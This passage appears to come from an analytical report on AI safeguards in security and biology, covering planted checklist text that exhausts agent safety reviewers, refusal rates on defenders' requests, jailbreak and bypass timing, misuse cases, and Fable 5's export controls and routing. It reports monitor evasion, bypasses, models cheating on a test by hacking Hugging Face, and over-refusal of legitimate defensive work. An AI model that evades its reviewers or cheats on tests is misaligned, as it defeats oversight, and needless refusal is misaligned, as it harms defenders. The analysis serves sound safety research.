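An attacker can also prevent a verdict without getting the safeguard to classify anything as dangerous. AI agents are programs in which a model takes actions, such as clicking, buying or running code, and many now have a second language model that reviews each action before it happens. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in web pages and files that the agent would read, and wrote it to resemble the reviewer's own safety checklist. The reviewer then worked through the extra items at great length before reaching a verdict.

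Zhou and colleagues developed the text on one open model, but it also lengthened the reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies by 13 to 63 times. Six earlier methods for wasting a model's time, which mostly distract it with puzzles or strange strings, lengthened the reasoning of a Claude model in the same role by at most 1.2 times. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the reviewer's narrow job, because it ignores a puzzle as irrelevant but treats more safety analysis as part of its work. A standard detector for prompt injection missed the text completely because it is fluent prose that looks like a security policy.

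An operator would normally set a time limit on each review, and must decide whether an action goes ahead (failing open) or is blocked (failing closed) when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both options on ten tasks in a mock online shop, with a limit of 30 seconds. When the system failed open, the agent filled in payment details and completed a purchase even though the reviewer had timed out on 10 of the 11 steps. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five without an attack.

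In another test, with several agents, a reviewer that had used up its output allowance let through malicious content it would normally have blocked. Exhausting the reviewer is more dangerous than inducing an ordinary refusal if the system fails open, because the attacker can then get a harmful action past the check. Exhaustion can also affect people who never touched the planted text. When several agents shared one reviewer, a single poisoned document could occupy it for 12 minutes, and the system completed 23% less work.

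Zhou and colleagues' results give mixed support to their argument that more capable reviewers do worse because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. In the shop, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini's reviews about 28-fold, but those of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, only 7-fold.

### What carries over to current models

All of these experiments used models available by June 2026, and many used much older ones. Even for the commercial models of that time, they don't establish the most useful number, which is the share of malware scans that a planted passage would stop. Cohen reports results for one file, and Guzmán Lorenzo ran each version of his weapons text once.

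The laboratory percentages can't fill that gap, because attacks tuned to one model usually failed on others. The attacks that did work across models used human-readable text. Cohen's file blocked products from two companies, and the false checklists slowed models from many. This is probably because tuned strings and altered photographs exploit the quirks of a single model, while a passage about weapons contains what every developer wants a classifier to catch. A new model may lose its predecessor's quirks, but its developer will still want to catch weapons content, so there is little reason to expect this weakness to disappear by itself.

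ChatGPT's result shows that a commercial system can read such a file to the end and report what the file does. Cohen did not test whether this tolerance has downsides. A system that disregards weapons text whenever it appears inside a file might also give too much help to a user who deliberately put a real request there, so a developer who reports fewer induced refusals should also report the rate of bypasses.

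## What do refusals cost defenders when nobody is exploiting them?

Security teams can lose a model's help even when nobody is exploiting its refusals, because much of their work resembles an attack. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) gives examples of this work: taking malware apart, studying exploits to work out how far the damage could spread, scanning a team's own network for weaknesses, and disabling persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder's program survive a restart. A defender asks how such a mechanism works in order to remove it, but an attacker might ask the same question to build one, so a filter that reacts to the words blocks both.

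Reading a request more carefully doesn't always show whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. A *proof of concept* is a small piece of code that shows a vulnerability is real. It lets a maintainer check that a patch works, but it can also give an attacker a start on a working exploit. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the material alone can't reveal which of the two is asking. Users can state their role, but an attacker can also claim to work in security.

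### A student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, researchers at the AI company Scale AI tried to measure how much refusals hinder defenders. They used 2,390 prompts, all from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers.

The three models date from 2024, which is old for this field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Campbell's post describes the overall 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's count also includes deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too generic to act on.

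The models most often refused requests for help with system hardening, or making a computer's settings more secure (43.8%), and malware analysis (34.3%). They refused 22.7% of requests about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused none about log analysis, which involves little attack vocabulary. But vocabulary doesn't obviously explain the rate for hardening, since you can ask how to lock down a server without mentioning exploits.

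The researchers counted refusals with software that searched for stock phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a good malware report might also contain. When three of them checked 200 replies by hand, they classified 35% as refusals, compared with the software's 50%. They therefore treat their rates as upper bounds, which may be too cautious for the overall rate. The published agreement figures imply that the software wrongly flagged about 35 of these replies and missed about 5 refusals among the 100 it passed. If it missed the same share in the full dataset, the two errors would roughly cancel. The malware-analysis figure is still probably too high.

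In the most quoted result, the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing any of 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers sorted existing prompts rather than writing matched pairs, so the prompts with these words may also have asked for riskier things. The rates imply that only about 5% of prompts contained any of the words, and that about seven in eight refusals were of prompts with none of them.

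So a simple keyword filter can't explain most of the refusals. The researchers found further evidence of this when they tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a predictor that used only the listed words and statements of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, as Xue and colleagues found with harmless variants of harmful prompts. This is harder for defenders to work around than a keyword filter, because they could avoid a few words more easily than the subject of their work.

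The models refused prompts more often when they claimed authorization. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. When the researchers had a language model remove these phrases, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, because attackers make such claims too. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The paper describes rewriting refused prompts but doesn't mention rerunning the originals, so some of the fall may be ordinary variation between runs. The highest rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both a listed word and a claim of authorization, seems to come from only about ten prompts.

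### Recent models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), a much more recent benchmark, gave ten models 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities. For each one, the researchers asked the model to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. Security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers counted all 430 analysis requests and the 157 lower-risk proof-of-concept requests as safe, and the remaining 703 requests as risky.

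Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a provider, refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, including the lower-risk ones, but they differed widely on analysis. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 analysis requests, so in practice it would explain a flaw but not demonstrate it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the analysis requests. A security team can plan around Astra's behavior, but would find it hard to predict which code reviews Opus 5.5 will accept.

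Providers' filters and fallbacks produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Saebo and colleagues counted a switch from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 as a refusal and stopped the test there. An ordinary user might still have received an answer from Opus 5, so the 62% figure overstates how often a Claude user would get no answer.

Some of these false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks, although it considers them probably benign, to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass, it added a classifier and acknowledged that the classifier flags routine coding and debugging more often. Before that change, the security specialist Matt Suiche had already complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers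 aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that just asking for secure code got him moved to a weaker model.

Refusals in this benchmark barely became more common as the danger increased, which makes a stricter filter harder to justify. Claude Opus 4.8 even refused more of the lower-risk proofs of concept (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%). It also tended to refuse late, after processing an average of nearly 247,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). Astra almost always refused immediately, which wastes less of a defender's time.

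Saebo and colleagues also tested whether a stated purpose matters by adding a short paragraph about coursework, defensive work, an authorized security test or a benchmark. On a subset of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 helped with 53% of safe requests when no purpose was stated and with 37% to 51% when one was, depending on the purpose. GPT-5.6 Terra instead became less strict with risky requests, refusing 21% to 51% of them, down from 55%. Three other models hardly changed. The study ran each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, claiming a legitimate purpose clearly doesn't backfire with every model, and Terra's result shows why developers hesitate to trust what users say about their purpose.

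### What happens when someone removes the refusals

Counting refusals doesn't show how useful a model's answers are when it doesn't refuse. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by comparing each of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with an *abliterated* version, a publicly released copy altered to remove most of its refusals. This comparison is fairer than one between Claude and Llama, which differ in many other ways, but the alteration may have changed more than the refusals.

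In the first set of tasks, the models had to judge whether code was vulnerable, name the type of weakness, and find the lines responsible. The original and abliterated models all gave usable answers about 92% to 99% of the time, so refusals can't have hindered defenders much here. The differences in accuracy were small and mixed. The original Gemma judged 58.4% of the code samples correctly and its abliterated version 57.2%, while the abliterated Qwen did slightly better than the original. Both abliterated models were better at finding vulnerable lines, but none of the models was accurate enough to be much help with this. The abliterated Gemma's first choice was right 10.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the original, and the abliterated Qwen's was right 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.1%.

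Li and colleagues found a much larger gap when they asked the Gemma models to repair 59 vulnerabilities in Java programs. They made each request in three ways: as an ordinary code review, with a statement of authorization, and with professional security terms.

| Stage the patch reached | Original Gemma | Abliterated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as a patch | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Applied to the code | 24.9% | 65.0% |
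| Compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Blocked the known attack | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Passed all tests | 1.1% | 3.4% |

Most of this gap came from the wording. The original Gemma produced 32 usable patches when the request looked like an ordinary code review, 13 when it included a statement of authorization, and 8 when it used security terms. The abliterated version's rate stayed at about two in three. With ordinary wording, the original model produced slightly more patches that passed every test than the abliterated one: two against one in Java, six against five in Python, and seven against four in C and C++. These counts are very small, but they don't suggest that removing refusals makes a model better at repairing code when the request is plainly worded.

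Li and colleagues conclude that refusals don't explain most of the difference in usefulness. That's convincing for the diagnostic tasks but less so for the Java patches, where the count of unusable answers combines refusals with malformed patches, so refusals could account for some or most of the drop from 32 to 8. They also ran the models locally, without the external filters that caused nearly all the closed models' refusals in CyberDualEval. Refusals therefore don't seem to be why defenders lose out when they diagnose code with a local model, though they largely seem to be the reason when someone asks Opus 5.5 for a proof of concept.

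### The asymmetry argument

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days.

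Attackers can choose a model that won't refuse them, so safeguards on hosted models mostly slow down defenders. Hugging Face calls this "the asymmetry problem". Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) adds that attackers don't need to jailbreak a hosted model when open-weight ones with far fewer restrictions are available, while defenders who rely on a hosted model have to go back to manual work when it refuses. Talos also reports that state-backed groups moved to self-hosted models after being banned by providers.

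The incident shows how refusals hinder defenders, but it is a poor example of criminals avoiding safeguards. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it when it published its account. OpenAI later disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had been looking for a way to cheat on a test. According to Talos, OpenAI had deliberately removed the models' safeguards for the exercise.

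CyberDualEval offers better evidence that attackers have alternatives. The three open-weight models it tested rarely refused and completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check. But they also completed 62% to 68% of the safe ones, more than any closed model did when refusals counted as failures. Defenders can download these models too, and Hugging Face found that doing so also let it keep the attack data and stolen credentials on its own machines.

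An attacker who wants the strongest hosted model also runs into refusals. How much this matters depends on how far hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones, and Talos and Anthropic disagree about that. Talos thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic described Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If Talos is right, attackers and defenders who are refused can both switch to an open-weight model and lose little. If Anthropic is right, both lose more. So the difference in model quality can't by itself explain why refusals would mainly burden defenders.

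A better explanation is that defenders have a harder time switching models. An attacker can take time to choose a model, while a defender may discover the refusal in the middle of an incident. Talos warns that buying the hardware for a private model can take months, and that most security teams lack the staff to run one. They can rent dedicated capacity instead, but it is often scarce, and shared capacity may be subject to the provider's filters again.

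A company may also need approval for the replacement model. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* notes that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model while Washington was debating restrictions on open-weight AI. An organization that bans Chinese software would have fewer models to choose from than a criminal group, which has no such rule. Vetted access to a less restricted hosted model would avoid some of these problems. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argues in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos.

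Defenders can reduce the burden of refusals by preparing for them. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model they can run themselves before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But working with open-weight models is Hugging Face's business. A small company without AI specialists is much less likely to have a replacement model ready, so the same refusal could delay its response far longer.

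## What harm do refusals prevent if they can be bypassed?

Refusals that can be bypassed may still prevent enough harm to justify the burden on defenders. Someone who asks for malware on a whim may give up when the model declines. A more determined person has to spend time and money on a bypass. Failed attempts also leave records on the developer's servers, which can help investigators find the people responsible.

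Critics answer that refusals that can be bypassed mostly stop people who were unlikely to do much damage. A skilled attacker can find a bypass or switch to an open-weight model, so refusals may be least effective against the most dangerous people.

Both sides can be right, so it helps to write the benefit as a product:

harm prevented = attempts × share stopped × share with no equal substitute × harm per success

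The share stopped is the fraction of people who never get the help they asked for. The next factor is the fraction of those people who can't get equally good help elsewhere. Harm per success means the extra harm someone does because of the model, so an attack that would have happened anyway doesn't count.

The following numbers are invented for illustration, and they assume at first that nobody has a substitute.

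| Requesters | Number | Harm each | Share stopped | People stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 950 | 1 | 90% | 855 | 855 of 950 |
| Skilled | 50 | 20 | 10% | 5 | 100 of 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.95 on average | 86% | 860 | 955 of 1,950 |

Refusals stop 86% of the people but prevent only 49% of the harm. Multiplying the averages in the bottom row gives 1,677, about 75% too high, so the calculation has to be separate for each group.

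Substitutes reduce the benefit further. Suppose that, among the people whom refusals stop, 80% of the unskilled and 20% of the skilled have no equally good substitute. The harm prevented then falls to 704 units, or 36% of the total. That is still a large share for a safeguard that hardly affects skilled attackers, but it depends heavily on how much harm skilled attackers can do. If each could do 200 units of harm instead of 20, refusals would prevent only 17% of the total, even with no substitutes. Biological weapons may be closer to this case, since a single success could be catastrophic.

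### What Anthropic blocked and what it missed

The most detailed public evidence about real misuse comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes only the most notable cases Anthropic detected, so someone who gave up after one refusal would not appear. The cases are therefore much better evidence about persistent actors than about casual misuse.

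Refusals worked best against openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards were less consistent with the developer's other requests, and Claude helped build a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic also blocked many, but not all, requests from a group in Yemen that was developing missile guidance software. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that would keep working after Anthropic banned its accounts.

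Some refusals blocked the worst part of a project but left the rest intact. Claude would not name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. It declined to help a Chinese operation with covert interrogation but helped the same operation recruit informants against Uyghurs in Syria. Claude also refused to write a surveillance report for Chinese security services, but on a later attempt it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

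The biology cases are better evidence that safeguards reduce harm. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, the researcher could only use two weak ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mainly clerical help, and it does not allege that the researcher intended harm. The formula would count this person as not stopped, although the safeguards probably removed most of the benefit of using Claude.

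Two other researchers worked on toxins with little interference from the classifier. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but this work involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer a user's intent in such fields, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access.

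### What the records add

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated because of the research topic and a link to a military institute, and found a reseller platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

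Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that disguised the platform's traffic. The operator regained access within days and later modified the platform to send biology prompts to models with more permissive safeguards. The refusal exposed the network but did not stop the research, and Claude later provided editorial help with it.

Records can reveal misuse without any refusal. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Some leads came from outside the company, including a tip from OpenAI about fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

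The developer has records because people use the model on its servers, and a refusal only helps to pick out the suspicious records. A refusal can also reduce what investigators see, because the developer can't monitor an actor who switches to a privately run model. If the developer has a good chance of identifying someone, quiet monitoring could therefore prevent more harm than an immediate refusal. That would be too risky for a biological weapon request, where the answer itself may do the damage.

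### How much work a bypass takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides the best independent measurements. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found a *universal jailbreak*, a bypass that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But experts needed 40 times as long to find a bypass for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that, more broadly, the time needed to find a bypass rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

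In 2026 tests, bypassing refusals also took hours or days. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team got Claude Fable 5 to give harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team's bypass sometimes worked for attacks in which the model takes several steps itself, according to a post by team leader Xander Davies quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

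The targets and tests differed, so these times are not directly comparable, but they do support the claim that better safeguards make misuse harder, at least for people who have to find their own bypass. A few days of expert work would deter most casual users but not an intelligence service.

The average effort per misuse can be much lower than the effort of finding a bypass. If a bypass takes ten hours to find and 1,000 people use it, the average is 36 seconds each. Automation may also reduce the human effort. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. How long a bypass keeps working therefore matters as much as how long it takes to find. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study and close bypasses.

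### Does the help make unskilled people more dangerous?

Stopping an unskilled person prevents little harm if the model's answer would not have enabled them to do much. Anthropic argues that Claude's answers can now enable such people to do much more. In its September report, it describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude to get into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. It also describes a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic and used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in a Syrian dialect.

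This is fairly weak evidence about novices. Nobody knows what these people would have achieved without Claude, and several of the other actors in Anthropic's cases already had relevant skills. One group of suspected Chinese spies included two undergraduates, but they were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. The Yemeni group already had expertise in the weapons it was working on. The cases are stronger evidence that one person can now do the work of a team than that a beginner can do the work of an expert. A trial that randomly assigned beginners to work with or without a model could separate these two effects.

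Anthropic relies mainly on its own tests for biology. It says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how much a novice gains from the models.

If Anthropic is right about hacking, the benefit of imperfect refusals is larger than the example suggests. Suppose access to the model let each of the 950 unskilled people do 5 units of harm instead of 1. If refusals stopped the same share of each group as before, and the people they stopped had no substitute for the model, they would prevent 76% of the total harm instead of 49%. This increase would be smaller if models also made it easier for unskilled people to find bypasses.

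### Open-weight models as substitutes

The share of people with no equal substitute depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. Cisco Talos and Anthropic disagree about the size of that gap, but AISI has measured it for cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

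On this evidence, refusals mostly delay access to a given level of hacking ability. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before such abilities may be available without the same safeguards. The delay is useful if defenders use it to find and fix vulnerabilities, which is harder when the safeguards also block their requests. Each stronger closed model starts a new delay, but refusing a task that open models can already do has almost no benefit.

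The gap also depends on the task. Anthropic co-founder Clark notes that AISI found a larger gap on some tasks than on its narrow cyber tests, and he thinks open models generalize less well than their scores suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives his view some support. It found that the Chinese model Kimi K3, then about to become open-weight, performed significantly below the newest leading models. But Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block work on exploits or other offensive operations, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

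The behaviour of attackers also suggests that open models are not equal substitutes for Claude. People in Anthropic's cases used stolen keys, false identities and covert resellers to reach Claude when they could have downloaded an open model. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Convenience may explain part of this, and some actors used both kinds of model. A consultant for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to help design a national surveillance platform, but the platform runs on local models, so banning the account did not shut it down.

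Open-weight developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. For a while, then, users refused by one model may find fewer equally capable alternatives for biology than for hacking, at least if they can't retrain a model.

### The Fable 5 export controls

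In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models because of a reported bypass. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Amazon's researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that demonstrated an exploit.

Amazon notified Anthropic of the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models.

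On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. When it didn't, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

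The two sides described the bypass very differently. Anthropic called it narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known. The company argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to bypasses, and that recalling models over findings like this one would halt new releases across the industry.

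Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but thought Anthropic could easily resolve it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of overconfidence and of dismissing the bypass as an isolated case.

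Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government had overreacted to it. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic's new, stricter classifier was blocking the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a review of the "diversion risks now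 presented" by the models. That wording doesn't show whether the original bypass was dangerous.

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anyone could have used another model to get what Amazon obtained, so blocking it prevented almost no harm. The comparison can't show what a skilled attacker might have got from Fable 5 by using the same bypass on harder targets, though Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models.

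AISI's bypass looks more worrying than Amazon's, because Davies described malicious answers and some multi-step attacks. But Anthropic said on 12 June that every potential bypass disclosed to it had produced benign responses or minor findings. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing what AISI obtained and how much it had shared with Anthropic by then.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Judging by Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so companies could end up scoring bypasses of their own safeguards unless outsiders do the scoring.

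## Does sending flagged requests to a weaker model serve safety?

When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a message in the Claude app, a less capable Claude model normally answers instead. Such safety routing is a compromise between answering and refusing that gives harmless users some help while keeping the strongest model's abilities away from harmful users.

In Anthropic's version, the system blocks the chosen model's answer, or cuts it off partway, and sends the conversation to a second model, which has its own safeguards and can also refuse.

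OpenAI has used routing for a different purpose, which is to choose the model that responds to people in distress.

### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

Willison (2025) reproduces a September 2025 post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, about a routing system OpenAI had begun testing. When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to handle such topics with extra care. The system decides message by message, so the switch is temporary. Users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT.

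The second model here may be more capable than the first, but users lose the model they chose. Turley was responding to strong reactions over GPT-4o, an older model. One objection is that someone who selected GPT-4o did not consent to a reply from another model, and a sudden change of tone could upset them in the middle of a conversation about grief. Another is that people who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask about it. A notice beside each rerouted reply would disclose the switch, but a distressed person would also learn from it that software had flagged their message.

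Turley's post contains no evidence about whether the switch helps anyone. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare how people fare after rerouted and ordinary replies to similar messages. More careful replies could protect someone at risk of suicide, but not if the switch leads that person to use a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

### Withholding Fable 5's abilities

Anthropic built its system to withhold capability. In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic named three areas in which Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Users would see a notice each time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, added a fourth area, the development of leading AI models.

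The biology classifier was the broadest. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company now worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and about models that could carry out real scientific tasks. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Without specific training, Anthropic's strongest models beat software built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

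Anthropic's tests suggest that routing withholds a lot of cyber capability from people who ask openly. Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers kept sending those tasks to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of rerouting them, Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests, so they don't measure what a skilled attacker could get.

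According to the launch post, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of messages was probably much smaller. If every session had 20 messages and each affected session had one fallback, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of messages. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fallbacks were spread across users. A biologist could see one in almost every session, while a novelist might never see one.

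### Protein, hello and the August revision

Some early fallbacks had nothing to do with dangerous science. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that one of the newsletter's writers asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was downgraded to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer.

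*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes the case of Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported a fallback on the first turn of nearly every Claude Code session. In one session he had typed only "hello", and he wrote that the conversation contained no files or tool results. The greeting seems unlikely to be the cause, since the problem followed his account from session to session. The classifiers also read material such as saved memory, so something else sent with the message may have triggered them.

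These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate, and a product with millions of users will produce odd failures even if mistakes are rare. But Anthropic agreed that the classifier was too broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, says the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

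For the revision, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked outside and internal experts for comments. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause a fallback, and Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

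The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, so about 15 remain for every 100 before the change. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes), but the announcement doesn't include its miss rate. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from better detection and how much from a more permissive rule.

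The same caution applies to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It attributes part of this to a policy change that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, which probably restates the August result.

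By then Anthropic had also extended routing to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* set out different rules for each model:

| Flagged request | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
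| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Certain work on building leading AI models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No such classifier |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | May fall back in the apps; no recommended fallback for programs | Blocked | Blocked |

Under the rules for hacking, Opus 5 and 5.5 will scan source code for vulnerabilities, but scanning a compiled program, which is often all a malware analyst has, can cause a fallback. So can penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems.

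### The limits Anthropic hid

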